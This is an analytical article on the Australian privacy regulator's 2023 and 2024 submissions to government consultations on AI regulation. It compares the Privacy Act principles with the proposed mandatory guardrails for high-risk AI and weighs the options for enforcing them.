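# The Australian privacy regulator's submissions on AI regulation, 2023 and 2024

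## The regulator, the Privacy Act and the two consultations

The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is Australia's independent federal regulator of privacy and freedom of information. In 2023 and 2024 the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (the Department) asked the public how Australia should regulate artificial intelligence, and the OAIC sent a written submission each time. In 2023 it argued that the government should strengthen privacy law before considering a separate regime for AI. In 2024 it backed new duties for high-risk AI, which the government later set aside, but doubted that Australia needed a separate AI regulator.

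### What the OAIC does

The OAIC (2023) listed its three functions at the start of its first submission. It protects people's privacy under the Privacy Act 1988 and other laws. It oversees access to documents held by the federal government under the Freedom of Information Act 1982. It also has information management functions, which concern how government looks after the information it holds, under the Australian Information Commissioner Act 2010. The OAIC and the Privacy Act both sit in the Attorney-General's portfolio, but a different department ran the AI consultations.

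Angelene Falk led the office in 2023 as both Australian Information Commissioner and Privacy Commissioner. Carly Kind took over as Privacy Commissioner in February 2024, and Elizabeth Tydd succeeded Falk as Information Commissioner that August.

### How the Privacy Act works

The Privacy Act governs personal information, which it defines as any information or opinion about an identified or reasonably identifiable person. The information does not have to be true or recorded, so a chatbot's false statement about a named person can be personal information.

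Thirteen Australian Privacy Principles (APPs) set the rules for handling it. They follow information through its life, from collection through use and disclosure to storage and destruction. Suppose an insurer wants to train a model on its old claims files. The principles bear on whether it could gather those details in the first place, whether it may now put them to a new use, how well it guards them during the project, and when it has to get rid of them. The OAIC's later arguments lean on four of the thirteen:

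- APP 1: manage personal information openly, and keep a clear and current privacy policy.
- APP 5: tell people, around the time of collection, who is collecting their information and why.
- APP 10: take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate, up to date and complete.
- APP 11: take reasonable steps to protect the information from misuse, loss and unauthorised access, and destroy or de-identify it once there is no further need for it.

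The Act binds federal government agencies and, with some exceptions, private organisations with an annual turnover of more than $3 million. This threshold is awkward for AI because turnover is a poor guide to how many people a piece of software can affect. The Privacy Act Review, run by the Attorney-General's Department, proposed abolishing the threshold.

None of the principles depends on a particular technology. The OAIC considers this a strength because the Act applies whenever an organisation bound by it uses personal information to train, test or deploy an AI system, and will continue to apply as the systems change. Being technology-neutral also makes the principles somewhat vague. For example, they require a hospital to take "reasonable steps" without specifying how it should check the data behind a diagnostic model.

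The Act offers a partial remedy through APP codes, which are binding instruments that spell out how the principles apply to a sector or practice. One code requires federal agencies to do a privacy impact assessment for every project with a high privacy risk, which may include projects that automate decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people. The assessment is a systematic review of how a project might affect people's privacy, with recommendations for managing, reducing or removing those effects. In 2023 this duty applied only to agencies, so a bank planning the same kind of automated decision had no equivalent obligation under the code.

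### The 2023 discussion paper

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources opened its first consultation on 1 June 2023. In the department's media release, *Safe and responsible AI*, Ed Husic, then the industry minister, said that Australia already had some safeguards and that it was appropriate to consider whether they were "fit for purpose". The discussion paper put twenty questions to the public, and the law firm Cornwalls reprinted them in full in *Mind the Gap*. Question 2 asked which risks from AI Australia's existing regulatory approaches did not cover, and what regulatory action might reduce them. Question 18, which came close to directly inviting a response from the OAIC, asked how to build an AI risk process into existing assessment frameworks, "like privacy", without duplication.

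Australia had no statute written for AI at the time. According to *An AI balancing act* (Mellis and Thomas, 2023), the Department's paper pointed to general laws that apply to AI according to what it does, and to sector laws such as the rules for software in medical devices. Its examples of general laws included the Privacy Act, which applies when a developer uses personal information to build a system. The Department then laid out possible measures on a scale from voluntary to mandatory, including industry codes, technical standards, new legislation and outright bans.

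It also attached a draft risk-based approach. An organisation would rate its planned use of AI, and the rating would determine its duties. In a companion article Mellis and Thomas set out the levels:

| Risk | Impact | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Minor: limited, reversible or brief | Spam filters, general chatbots |
| Medium | High: ongoing and difficult to reverse | Loan assessments, tools for hiring and evaluating staff |
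| High | Very high: systemic, irreversible or perpetual | Surgical robots, self-driving cars making real-time decisions |

The duties could include impact assessments, notices to users, human oversight, public explanations, training, and monitoring with documentation. Several of these closely resemble measures in privacy law. An AI impact assessment is similar to a privacy impact assessment, and a notice that AI is in use is similar to the notice that APP 5 already requires. It is less clear whether this makes the AI versions redundant, because a privacy assessment starts from the handling of personal information, and some of the dangers of a surgical robot don't involve personal information.

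### The interim response of January 2024

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources counted over 500 submissions, more than a fifth of them from individuals. The Australian Government replied on 17 January 2024 with *Safe and Responsible AI in Australia Consultation, Interim Response* (2024).

The government concluded that existing laws probably "do not adequately prevent AI-facilitated harms before they occur", and that the response to harms afterwards also needed work. It reasoned that an AI system can make a great many decisions before anyone notices a fault, and that some of the damage is difficult or impossible to reverse, so a penalty or compensation payment may come too late. It therefore wanted to consider *ex ante* rules, meaning duties that apply before harm happens.

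Submitters broadly agreed that voluntary commitments were not enough for systems that could cause harm. Industry groups preferred to strengthen existing laws through amendments or guidance, while consumer and academic groups were more likely to call for new laws or a dedicated AI Act. Submitters named at least ten existing legislative frameworks that might need to be updated or clarified.

The Australian Government did not settle that dispute. It promised to consult on mandatory guardrails for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings, and said it might impose them through existing laws or a new framework. It would look to build on any mandatory guardrails that already existed. In the meantime, it planned a voluntary AI safety standard, talks with industry about labelling AI-generated material, and a temporary expert group. Low-risk uses were to continue "largely unimpeded".

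The government's response listed privacy reform among several pieces of work already in progress. The government had agreed in principle to extend privacy impact assessments to non-government bodies whose activities carried high privacy risks. But it was pursuing privacy reform and AI guardrails at the same time, whereas the OAIC had asked for existing frameworks to come first.

### High-risk AI in the 2024 proposals paper

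The promised consultation came in September 2024 with the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024). By then the Department had made its criticism of existing law more specific. It argued that many Australian statutes place duties on the business that uses an AI system but few on the company that built it, that each statute covers only its own field, and that enforcement differs between statutes. The Privacy Act fits this description only in part. It binds a developer that trains a model on personal information, provided the developer is large enough, but it does not cover a dangerous system that handles no personal information.

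The Department proposed two routes by which AI could count as high-risk. The first depends on the intended or foreseeable use. An organisation would have to consider the risk of adverse effects on:

- an individual's human rights, under Australian law and Australia's international obligations;
- an individual's physical or mental health or safety;
- an individual's legal position, including defamation and effects of similar significance;
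- groups of people, or the collective rights of cultural groups;
- the broader economy, society, environment and rule of law.

It would then weigh how severe and extensive those effects were, considering who would be harmed, how many people would be affected, how likely the harm was and how well any precautions worked. Software that scans CVs and decides who is suitable for a job would be high-risk. Software that fills in payroll forms from attendance records probably would not. Facial recognition could fall into either category, depending on whether it unlocks a person's own phone or decides who gets a government service.

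The 2024 principles defined high risk more broadly than the 2023 draft, which had put hiring tools in the middle tier and kept the top tier for uses such as surgical robots. Some hiring tools now counted as high-risk because the test considered effects on rights and access to work as well as irreversible damage. The Department acknowledged an alternative, a fixed list of high-risk uses like the one the European Union had adopted and Canada was considering. It was concerned that a list could capture harmless uses, and asked for views on which approach would give enough certainty.

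The other route covers general-purpose AI models, which people can use or adapt for many purposes. Nobody can foresee all the applications of such a model, so a test based on foreseeable use does not work. The Department proposed applying the guardrails to every general-purpose model. It also asked whether a technical threshold, such as the amount of computation, would better identify the high-risk ones.

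### The ten guardrails

The guardrails would bind both developers, who build or adapt AI models and applications, and deployers, who use AI systems to provide a product or service. In shortened form, an organisation would have to:

1. Set up and publish an accountability process, including a strategy for complying with the rules.
2. Run a process to identify and reduce risks.
3. Protect its AI systems, and manage the quality and origin of their data.
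4. Test models and systems, and monitor them after deployment.
5. Make meaningful human oversight possible.
6. Tell end-users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content.
7. Give affected people a way to challenge the use of AI or its outcomes.
8. Share information with other organisations in the supply chain so that they can deal with risks.
9. Keep records that let third parties assess compliance.
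10. Carry out conformity assessments, which check and certify compliance with the guardrails.

The last of these was the furthest from ordinary privacy regulation. An organisation would need an assessment of a high-risk system before placing it on the market, then periodically and after significant changes. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources left open whether the developer, an outside firm or a government body would do the assessment. It had raised the idea earlier, in a release on the interim response that mentioned "possible forms of certification".

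Elsewhere the guardrails overlapped considerably with privacy law, as the Department acknowledged. It intended guardrail 3 to complement the Privacy Act and noted that guardrail 6 intersected with proposed privacy reforms on automated decisions. Complying with the guardrails would not exempt anyone from the Privacy Act.

### Three options for imposing them

The Department asked which legal vehicle should carry the guardrails. It offered three, and set out the advantages and drawbacks of each.

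| Option | Advantages the Department gave | Drawbacks the Department gave |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1: amend existing laws one by one | Businesses and regulators know these laws; less duplication for firms in a single sector; room to learn step by step; rules suited to each context | Likely to worsen gaps and inconsistencies; some regulators may lack resources, skills or interest; pre-market duties only where current law allows them; possibly slower; heavier burden on firms in several sectors |
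| Option 2: pass a framework law that existing regulators apply | The same familiarity; one set of definitions and guardrails; easier alignment with other countries; fewer loopholes between laws | Existing limits on scope and powers remain; duties may not reach developers; enforcement may differ; agencies must coordinate their reforms, which takes time |
| Option 3: pass an AI Act with its own regulator | Consistent definitions and enforcement; full coverage, developers included; one law in place of many amendments; easier alignment with the EU and Canada; a centre of expertise for other regulators | Added complexity and duplicate duties unless the drafting prevents them; harder coordination among regulators; time and money to find or create the regulator |

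Under Option 2, which the OAIC later preferred, a framework law would contain the definition of high-risk AI and the text of the guardrails. Its provisions would become enforceable only when Parliament or a minister amended another law to refer to them. The other law's existing regulator would then enforce them, using the penalties it already had.

For privacy, this would mean amending the Privacy Act to refer to the guardrails and leaving enforcement to the OAIC. The Act's limits would still apply, so a company below the $3 million threshold would stay out of the OAIC's reach unless Parliament also changed the threshold or another amended law covered the company. The Department credits Option 2 with providing coverage where there are gaps between regimes, but also lists the survival of those gaps as a limitation. Both can be true if agencies amend enough laws, but the framework law does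 not guarantee that they will.

Option 3 would keep more of the existing regulatory system than its name suggests. The Department envisaged exceptions under which a sector's own law would take precedence over the AI Act if it met or exceeded the Act's standard. Existing regulators would keep their functions. The government could create a new agency as the AI regulator or give the job to an existing regulator with expanded powers.

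## The 2023 submission: strengthen privacy law first

In its submission of 18 August 2023, the OAIC argued that the government should first find out how far it could strengthen its existing laws, and only then consider a separate regime for AI.

The argument rests on the Privacy Act's technology-neutral principles, which already apply to AI that uses personal information. The OAIC called this "future-proofing" and cited its own guide to data analytics as an example. The guide applies principles that had been in force for nearly a decade to techniques that had changed a great deal since then. This is fairly weak evidence, because it shows only that the regulator thinks the principles still fit, not that companies follow them.

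The OAIC also thought that general principles let an organisation match its precautions to its size, resources and business model. Where the principles are too general, APP codes can add detail, and privacy impact assessments can apply the principles to a single project. The OAIC therefore recommended that the Department resolve any gaps in privacy regulation through the Privacy Act, though it did not propose to deal with every danger from AI that way.

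### What the surveys asked

The Department's discussion paper had named low public trust as one reason Australians were slow to adopt AI. The OAIC replied that good privacy practice would help build this trust, and supported this with four figures from its *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2023* (2023).

Lonergan Research, a polling company, ran the survey online from 18 to 28 March 2023. It recruited 1,916 adults from a research panel and used quotas and weights to match the sample to the population. Everyone answered the general questions, but the AI questions were in two optional modules; 1,626 people answered one and 1,642 answered the other. The OAIC repeated the survey in 2026 but did not ask all of the same questions.

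| What respondents had to answer | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Which are the biggest privacy risks you face today? (Select all that apply) | 43% chose AI using their personal information | 69%, same question |
| How comfortable are you with government agencies using AI and your personal information to make decisions about you? | 54% uncomfortable | Not repeated |
| How comfortable are you with businesses doing so? | 61% uncomfortable | Not repeated |
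| Which conditions are essential before an organisation uses AI to make a decision that might affect you? (Select all that apply) | 69% chose strict privacy rules for the organisation | 76%, but the rules now also had to bind outside AI providers |

The 69% figure from 2023 is the closest to the OAIC's argument, but it supports that argument less than it appears to, because respondents could choose as many conditions as they liked and nobody asked them whether they would prefer a stronger Privacy Act or a new AI law. Slightly more chose a right to human review (73%) and being told about the use of AI (71%), while 57% wanted tests for bias and 56% wanted a third party to validate the system's accuracy. So people wanted privacy rules along with several other protections.

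Concern seems to have grown since. In the OAIC's *Australian Community Attitudes to Privacy Survey 2026* (2026), the share naming AI as a major privacy risk was 26 percentage points higher than in 2023. Only credit reporting had a larger increase, and the OAIC had changed the label for that risk. But respondents chose every listed risk more often than in 2023, and the method had also changed. The Social Research Centre surveyed 1,504 adults from a probability-based panel, almost all of them online, between 16 and 30 March 2026. The survey's explanation of AI now included a statement that organisations might share personal information with the companies behind products such as ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. These changes could explain some of the rise, though probably not most of it.

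Answers to the newer questions suggest that people judge AI by its use. In 2026, 64% found it acceptable to use AI with personal information to detect fraud, but only 25% accepted it for automated decisions about eligibility or risk, such as loan approvals. The OAIC also found that 71% objected to an organisation training AI on a customer's information after the service it was provided for had ended.

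### The reforms the OAIC wanted

"Strengthen privacy law" had a fairly definite meaning in August 2023. The Attorney-General's Department had published its Privacy Act Review report that February, with 116 proposals, and the OAIC (2023) had welcomed it as "an important milestone". The Department's AI discussion paper mentioned a few proposals that would make automated decisions more transparent. In its submission, the OAIC added others that it thought would reduce the privacy risks of AI:

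- A fair and reasonable test for every collection, use and disclosure of personal information, with an exception where a law requires or authorises the handling.
- A privacy impact assessment before any "high privacy risk activity", by every organisation that the Act covers and not only by federal agencies.
- Rights for individuals to ask what an organisation has done with their information, to object to its practices and to request erasure.
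- A mid-tier civil penalty for privacy breaches that are neither "serious" nor "repeated", along with infringement notices for administrative breaches and stronger powers to gather information.

It also supported smaller duties that would require organisations to record their purposes for handling personal information and to make a senior employee responsible for privacy.

The OAIC described the fair and reasonable test as a new "keystone" for the Act. Much of existing privacy law relies on telling people what will happen to their information and, in some cases, getting their consent. The law firm MinterEllison writes in *The long road to Australian privacy reform* that the government later supported the test because it wanted to move away from this model, which leaves individuals to manage their own privacy.

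AI makes the older model harder to defend. The consultancy Salinger Privacy argued in its *Submission in response to the Safe and Responsible AI in Australia* (2023) that people can't give informed and specific consent to uses that even the organisation may not foresee. It cited a South Korean case in which a company trained a chatbot on customers' private messages, relying on a clause about "new service development" in the terms of its messaging apps. The privacy regulator decided that this did not amount to consent and fined the company. The case also supports the OAIC's position, since the regulator used an ordinary privacy law against an AI developer.

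The erasure right is less straightforward, because a company can delete a customer's record and still have a model that it trained on the record. The OAIC did not explain what should happen then. Salinger Privacy wanted the regulator to be able to order "algorithmic disgorgement", as the US Federal Trade Commission already does. Such an order makes a company delete models or algorithms that it built with improperly obtained data.

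### The lender example

The OAIC illustrated the fair and reasonable test with a financial institution that uses AI to process applications. The model infers new information about an applicant from existing data. The OAIC thought it might be unfair or unreasonable to let the inferred information influence the decision, particularly if the applicant did not expect this use.

To see what the test would change, suppose a bank's model infers from a shift in a loan applicant's spending that he has recently separated from his partner. The bank treats this as a sign that he may miss repayments and rejects his application.

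The existing principles already apply to the inference. Salinger Privacy pointed to OAIC guidance from 2018 which treats inferred personal information as information that the organisation has collected. The bank must therefore meet the rules on collection:

- The information has to be reasonably necessary for the bank's work.
- The bank has to collect it by lawful and fair means.
- If the inference is about something sensitive, such as his health, stricter limits apply.
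- Under APP 5, the bank has to take reasonable steps to tell him about the collection.

If the bank obtained his transaction records to run his account, it can reuse them for credit decisions only where the Act permits the new purpose. APP 10 also requires the bank to take reasonable steps to make sure the information is accurate, which is difficult when the information is a guess about someone's marriage.

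A careful bank could plausibly satisfy all of this. It could show that separation helps predict missed payments, describe its analysis of transactions in a privacy notice, and check that the model's guesses are usually right. The current fairness rule would not necessarily stop the bank, because that rule concerns collection. The new test would extend to use and disclosure, according to *Privacy Act Review Report key points and what it means for business*, a guide published by the legal directory Chambers. It would also be objective and cover the purposes and effects of the handling.

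The bank would then have to justify using the inference against the applicant, even if it had complied with every other rule. Its own belief that the practice was fair would not be enough. It would matter whether a reasonable person would expect a bank to search his spending for signs of a separation, and whether the gain in accuracy was large enough to justify refusing credit on that basis.

The test's outcome is uncertain, and the OAIC said only that the practice "may be" unfair or unreasonable. It saw this flexibility as an advantage because the standard could adapt to new technology. However, a bank has to apply the test before anyone knows how the regulator or a court will apply it. Guidance and decided cases would reduce the uncertainty, but they take time.

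The OAIC's other example was an AI system that advertises the same product to different people at different prices. Salinger Privacy described a real case, in which the consumer group Choice found that the dating app Tinder charged some users more based on their age and also varied prices by suburb. Salinger Privacy considered the age-based prices unlawful discrimination, but thought the suburb-based prices might be lawful despite seeming unfair. A fair and reasonable test could cover pricing that is lawful but seems unfair, if the company uses personal information to set the prices.

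### Impact assessments and regulatory overlap

The OAIC wanted to avoid duplication between the proposed AI duties and similar duties in privacy law. It noted that AI impact assessments resemble privacy impact assessments, that the records for an AI system might contain the same information as the map of data flows in a privacy assessment, and that the Review had proposed explanations like those in the Department's draft. It suggested guidance on how to use the same work to meet both sets of duties.

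This is sensible, but a privacy assessment is not interchangeable with an algorithmic impact assessment. Salinger Privacy proposed putting the privacy assessment inside a larger algorithmic impact assessment, which would also check for biased data, attacks that extract training data from a model, and drops in performance when conditions change. A hospital could handle every patient record lawfully and still buy a diagnostic model that works badly on its patients. The OAIC's guidance encourages organisations to look beyond strict legal compliance and consider whether the community would accept a project, but that falls short of testing the model.

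Salinger Privacy also wanted organisations to publish the assessment and send it to a regulator, which could pause or stop the project. The OAIC proposed requiring organisations to do the assessment, but did not ask for a power to veto the project.

The OAIC did not consider it "necessarily a negative outcome" for several regulators to cover the same conduct, particularly if the overlap was well managed, and thought it worse to leave gaps that expose people to harm. It accepted that regulators should avoid unnecessary duplication, and noted its agreements with other agencies and its membership of the Digital Platform Regulators Forum. In a later submission to the Treasury on unfair trading practices, the OAIC explained that two laws might reasonably cover the same act because privacy law protects a human right against arbitrary interference, while consumer law is about fair trading and competition.

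I find this persuasive on its own terms, but it weakens the case for putting privacy reform first.

If a gap in the law does more harm than an overlap, the government has a reason to legislate for AI early and resolve the duplication later.

### What privacy law leaves out

The OAIC argued that privacy law applies to AI, but not that it is enough. Other submitters in 2023 generally agreed that the Privacy Act mattered and needed reform, though most of their objections concerned what the Act does not cover.

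The most obvious omission is small business. The turnover threshold can exempt a start-up whose tool screens thousands of job applicants. Salinger Privacy urged the government to abolish the exemption, while the OAIC only cited, in a footnote, the Review's proposal to do so. That would be enough if Parliament adopted the proposal, which the public would probably support. In the OAIC's 2023 survey, 77% thought that small businesses should have the same duties as larger ones.

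Data that falls outside the definition of personal information is harder to deal with. Salinger Privacy argued that an organisation can single someone out and treat them differently without knowing who they are, a practice it calls "individuation". For example, an advertiser might follow one phone across many websites and show its owner only expensive offers. Salinger Privacy wanted the definition to cover individuation explicitly, and thought the Review's proposed wording would not.

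The charity Digital Rights Watch (2023) raised the related problem of proxies, such as a postcode that stands in for race. The Privacy Act covers a postcode in a named person's file, because it is personal information. But the postcode may be accurate and a lender may have collected it properly, so the existing principles do little about the discrimination. The fair and reasonable test might help, but not if an organisation used only de-identified data about whole neighbourhoods.

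The OAIC's guidance partly addresses inferences by already counting them as collected information, and the Review proposed writing this into the Act. De-identified data remained a weak point. The International Association of Privacy Professionals reported in *Australia's government responds to the Privacy Act Review Report* that specific protections for it were among the few proposals that the government noted without accepting.

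Other harms need a remedy that privacy law does not provide, even when personal information is involved. Queensland University of Technology researchers Simcock, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) gave examples from government in *Discussion Paper Submission*. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of the court held that a "decision" under the main federal judicial review statute requires a mental process. A computer has no such process, so a person may be unable to challenge an automated decision under that statute. The researchers wanted Parliament to amend the statute's definition of "decision".

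Simcock and colleagues also discussed robodebt, the government scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. They thought manual review would probably have reduced many of its problems, and noted that no statute required humans to oversee and review automated outputs. The rights the OAIC supported would have helped only somewhat. They would have let a person ask what an agency had done with their information, but the researchers wanted agencies to give reasons for the decision itself and courts to be able to review it.

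Digital Rights Watch also raised harms to groups, such as racial profiling through predictive policing, and wanted to ban some uses of AI outright. It asked for a separate AI law as well as privacy reform. The Human Technology Institute (2023), at the University of Technology Sydney, favoured technology-neutral law by default but also recommended an AI Commissioner and an Australian AI Act.

The OAIC could accept most of these points. It had said that the Privacy Act complements other laws, and its call to strengthen "existing frameworks" was not limited to privacy. A government could respond to *Pintarich* by amending the judicial review statute, without passing an AI Act. The remaining disagreement is mostly about timing, because Digital Rights Watch did not want to delay an AI law until the older laws were improved.

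The consequences of waiting depended on how quickly privacy reform arrived. The government replied to the Review on 28 September 2023, about six weeks after the OAIC's submission. According to the law firm Clayton Utz in *Australian privacy law reforms 01*, the government agreed to 38 of the 116 proposals and agreed "in principle" to another 68, which meant more consultation and a full impact analysis before any final decision. The fair and reasonable test and the removal of the small business exemption were both among the 68.

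## The 2024 submission: support for guardrails, doubts about an AI regulator

In its second submission, the OAIC accepted that high-risk AI needed duties beyond those in privacy law. It broadly supported the Department's definition of high-risk AI and the content of the ten guardrails, but had doubts about who should enforce them.

The OAIC liked the definition because it was based on human rights. An organisation deciding whether its system was high-risk would have to consider harm to privacy alongside harms such as discrimination. The OAIC also thought it useful that the definition resembled the European and Canadian approaches, because personal information crosses borders. Australia has no federal human rights charter and, according to the Department's proposals paper, federal human rights legislation deals mostly with discrimination. The definition therefore also referred to Australia's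 treaty obligations, which include a right to privacy.

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services, was less sure that organisations could apply the definition. In *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it asked when a risk becomes a high risk if an AI system contributes only one significant element to a credit decision. The bank in the earlier lending example, whose model inferred that a loan applicant had separated from their partner, would face this question.

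### How the guardrails compare with the privacy principles

The OAIC matched four of the guardrails to privacy principles that already bind organisations.

| Guardrail | Matching principle | What the guardrail adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1: accountability process | APP 1: practices, procedures and systems for complying with the principles and handling complaints | A strategy for complying with other laws too; clear staff roles and training; publication |
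| 2: risk management | APP 1, as above | Attention to any harm to people, groups or society, before the system is in use and throughout its life |
| 3: data governance and security | APP 10: accurate, up-to-date and complete personal information; APP 11.1: protection from misuse, loss and unauthorised access | Rules for data that is not personal; representative data of known and lawful origin; protection of the AI system itself |
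| 6: informing people | APP 5: notice about the collection of personal information | Notice of AI-enabled decisions and interactions with AI; best efforts to make AI-generated content detectable |

The OAIC wrote that guardrail 3 "substantially overlaps" with the principles on accuracy and security. That description is fairer for a single record than for a whole dataset. The Department gave the example of a bowel screening tool affected by cultural differences in patients' diets. A developer could hold an accurate record of every patient in its training data, as APP 10 requires, and still build a tool that works badly for people whose diets differ from those patients' diets.

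Guardrail 6 differs from APP 5 mainly in timing. A bank customer might receive an APP 5 notice when she opens an account, years before an AI system assesses her for a loan. Guardrail 6 would require the bank to tell her that it used AI in the loan decision. The Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Bill 2024, then before Parliament, would partly fill this gap by requiring privacy policies to cover automated decisions that significantly affect people's rights or interests. But the customer would have to find and read the policy. ASIC doubted that even direct notices achieve much, because its earlier work had shown that people overlook, misunderstand or forget warnings.

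The OAIC did not match any principle to the guardrails on testing, human oversight or conformity assessment. Privacy law covers these areas much less, which is a good reason to have the guardrails as well.

### The "default regulator" of AI

The OAIC concluded from these overlaps that it was "in many ways the default regulator of AI". AI systems depend on data that often includes personal information, and the Privacy Act applies across industries, so the OAIC already has to respond to many of the harms that AI causes. Later in the submission, it described itself as probably the best placed regulator to address many of these harms.

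No law gives the OAIC this title, and it did not claim to be the only regulator of AI or ask to enforce all the guardrails. It immediately added that the guardrails span several fields and that regulators would need to work together. Others were more willing to consider a larger role for it. The Human Technology Institute named the OAIC as an example of an existing regulator that could enforce the guardrails alone. Swinburne University of Technology (2024) suggested expanding the OAIC's remit as one way to give businesses training and support.

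Overlap with the guardrails is weak evidence for the claim, because other regulators' rules overlap with them too. The eSafety Commissioner, which regulates online safety, found that its binding code for search engines, in effect since March 2024, generally aligned with guardrails 1, 2, 4 and 6 (eSafety, 2024). Guardrail 4 covers testing, for which the OAIC had offered no equivalent. ASIC listed overlaps between financial law and guardrails 1, 2 and 7, because licensed firms must already manage risks and have a system for resolving disputes.

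The breadth of the Privacy Act gives the OAIC a better argument. ASIC can't act against a hospital, but the OAIC can if the hospital mishandles patient records. The OAIC is the default regulator in the sense that it can act against more kinds of organisation than most regulators can, as long as the case involves personal information and the organisation isn't an exempt small business.

### Freedom of information

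The OAIC also wrote as the freedom of information regulator. It noted that reforms to make AI-assisted decisions more transparent would cover only decisions about individuals. If an agency used AI to choose which towns get flood defences, the reforms would not cover that choice, even though it would affect thousands of people. The guardrails would cover it if the system counted as high-risk, which is partly why the OAIC supported them.

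The OAIC said agencies should first publish a notice that they use an AI system, with a general description of how it works. People could then ask for a specific explanation and use it to seek a review. The notice has to come first because people can't question a system they don't know about. The OAIC also wanted safeguards to identify the inputs and establish how far the output influenced the final decision, so that officials would continue to decide independently.

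The OAIC's proposal goes beyond the guardrails. Under guardrail 9, an organisation would keep detailed records, but mainly for regulators and assessors. Under guardrail 7, it would give information to people affected by the system. Neither would let the general public ask how a government system works. The proposal also comes closer to the reasons and court review that the Queensland University of Technology researchers wanted in 2023.

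When an agency buys an AI system, the supplier may hold the information that would explain a decision, which complicates the right of access. The OAIC said that the Freedom of Information Act preserves this right when agencies use contractors, but not as directly as the Privacy Act secures privacy rights. It suggested a more direct right, with duties to disclose information about government AI proactively and on request. It did not explain how this would work with trade secrets, which the Department wanted to protect when developers share information under guardrail 8.

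### The case for Option 2

The OAIC considered Option 2 the most suitable of the three options. Under it, existing regulators would apply a new framework law. The OAIC expected Option 1, amending laws one by one, to leave gaps and inconsistencies, and doubted that it would improve those laws enough to deal with high-risk AI. It also objected that Option 1 would confine regulators to their current powers, but the Department had listed the same limitation for Option 2, so this objection doesn't favour either option.

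The privacy regulator objected to Option 3, an AI Act with its own regulator, first on the grounds of duplication. It also doubted that a single body could know enough about all the areas of law involved, since guardrail 3 alone touches on privacy, copyright and critical infrastructure. It thought people harmed by an AI system might not know where to complain.

The OAIC also argued that many high-risk technologies were still emerging, so the gaps in existing law were not yet clear and regulators needed time to work out how their laws applied. It said a new regulatory model might quickly become outdated, and suggested that the government could consider an AI regulator "at a later point in time".

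The OAIC also thought that, under Option 2, the government might need to strengthen the underlying laws before introducing a way to enforce the guardrails. For privacy, this meant a second round of reforms from the Privacy Act Review, which the OAIC expected to include the fair and reasonable test and wider use of privacy impact assessments. The government had introduced only the first round. The OAIC's preferred option could therefore have delayed enforcement of the guardrails until the government finished a separate reform that was already slow.

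After that, Parliament could write many of the guardrails into the Privacy Act, or an APP code could set them out. A code would be quicker, but it can only add detail to the privacy principles. For example, it could specify how to check the accuracy of personal information in training data, but it probably could not require a manufacturer to certify a surgical robot.

Existing regulators would also need more resources and a strong way to coordinate their work, including deciding who handles which complaint and taking joint enforcement action. As one example of coordination, the OAIC cited the Digital Platform Regulators Forum (DP-REG), which it had formed in March 2022 with eSafety, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission and the Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA). It also cited the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which has its own chief executive and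 staff. The British forum runs an AI and Digital Hub, where innovators can get combined advice on the rules of all its member regulators.

DP-REG would have to expand to do this job, because the guardrails apply well beyond digital platforms. ASIC, for example, is not a member, although credit scoring is one of the more obvious high-risk uses of AI.

The four DP-REG members made a joint submission in 2023 that supported looking at how existing frameworks might apply to AI (DP-REG, 2023). They made another in 2024, which Carly Kind signed for the OAIC. DP-REG (2024) backed Option 2 and repeated the concerns about duplication and complaints. It also warned that a law written for one technology might not keep up with changes in that technology.

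### Testing the objections to an AI regulator

The warning about keeping up also applies to Option 2, since the framework law would contain a definition of high-risk AI and the same guardrails. To address this problem, Angus, Bailo and colleagues (2024), a group of thirteen researchers, proposed in their submission on the guardrails that Parliament pass an AI Act and leave the details to binding instruments. The government could update these instruments without new legislation. This approach would work under either option.

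Option 2 does not solve the problem of complaints either. If a bank's AI system wrongly rejects a man for a loan, he might have privacy, credit and discrimination complaints, each for a different body. DP-REG was right that he may not know AI was involved, but guardrail 6 is supposed to ensure that he is told. The consumer group Choice wanted a digital ombudsman to handle complaints, including those about AI. That would give him one place to go, though Choice also wanted an AI Act and an AI Commissioner.

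The argument about expertise is stronger. ACMA (2024) thought a single AI regulator would not know high-risk industries well enough to apply the guardrails effectively. A telecommunications regulator already knows how phone scams work, while an AI regulator would have to learn this. But an AI regulator would know more about models, and both ACMA and DP-REG acknowledged that existing regulators needed better technical skills. Under Option 2, someone would have to provide those skills to every regulator, and a central body would be an obvious candidate.

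The OAIC's concern about duplication is harder to assess because in 2023 it considered gaps in the law worse than overlaps. The two positions are compatible up to a point, since in 2023 it was defending overlap between laws with different purposes. Under Option 3, the OAIC and an AI regulator might both order a company to fix the same dataset for the same reason, which is more wasteful. The Department had suggested exceptions for sectors with adequate existing laws, but the OAIC did not discuss whether these would prevent such duplication.

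If gaps are still worse than overlaps, though, the OAIC's choice is difficult to justify by its own reasoning. Option 2 leaves gaps wherever Parliament fails to amend an existing law. Option 3 would cover those gaps from the start and leave regulators to sort out the overlaps. The OAIC's preference makes sense only if the government also completes the reforms that the OAIC wanted done first.

### What others told the Department

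The OAIC also had an interest in the outcome, because a new AI regulator might take over some of its work and compete with it for money and staff. The same is true of the other DP-REG members and ASIC, so their agreement adds less support than it might seem.

ASIC acknowledged the drawbacks of its preference more openly than most. It thought Options 1 and 2 would divide responsibility more clearly, and Option 2 would be more consistent. But it recognised that existing regulators would struggle to enforce the guardrails along the whole AI supply chain, and that Option 3 "would likely cure these limitations". It still worried that another regulator would make the system more complicated for everyone.

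Self-interest can't be the whole explanation, because the Productivity Commission, the government's research and advisory body, also rejected Option 3. In *Regulating AI in high-risk settings* (2024), it argued that a new AI Act would overlap with other laws and create uncertainty until courts had interpreted it. It said the government could give existing regulators more money or skills if they lacked them. The Commission shared the OAIC's doubts about an AI regulator but was much less keen on the guardrails. It thought people might be overstating the benefits of uniform rules under Option 2, and it opposed pre-emptive rules for general-purpose models.

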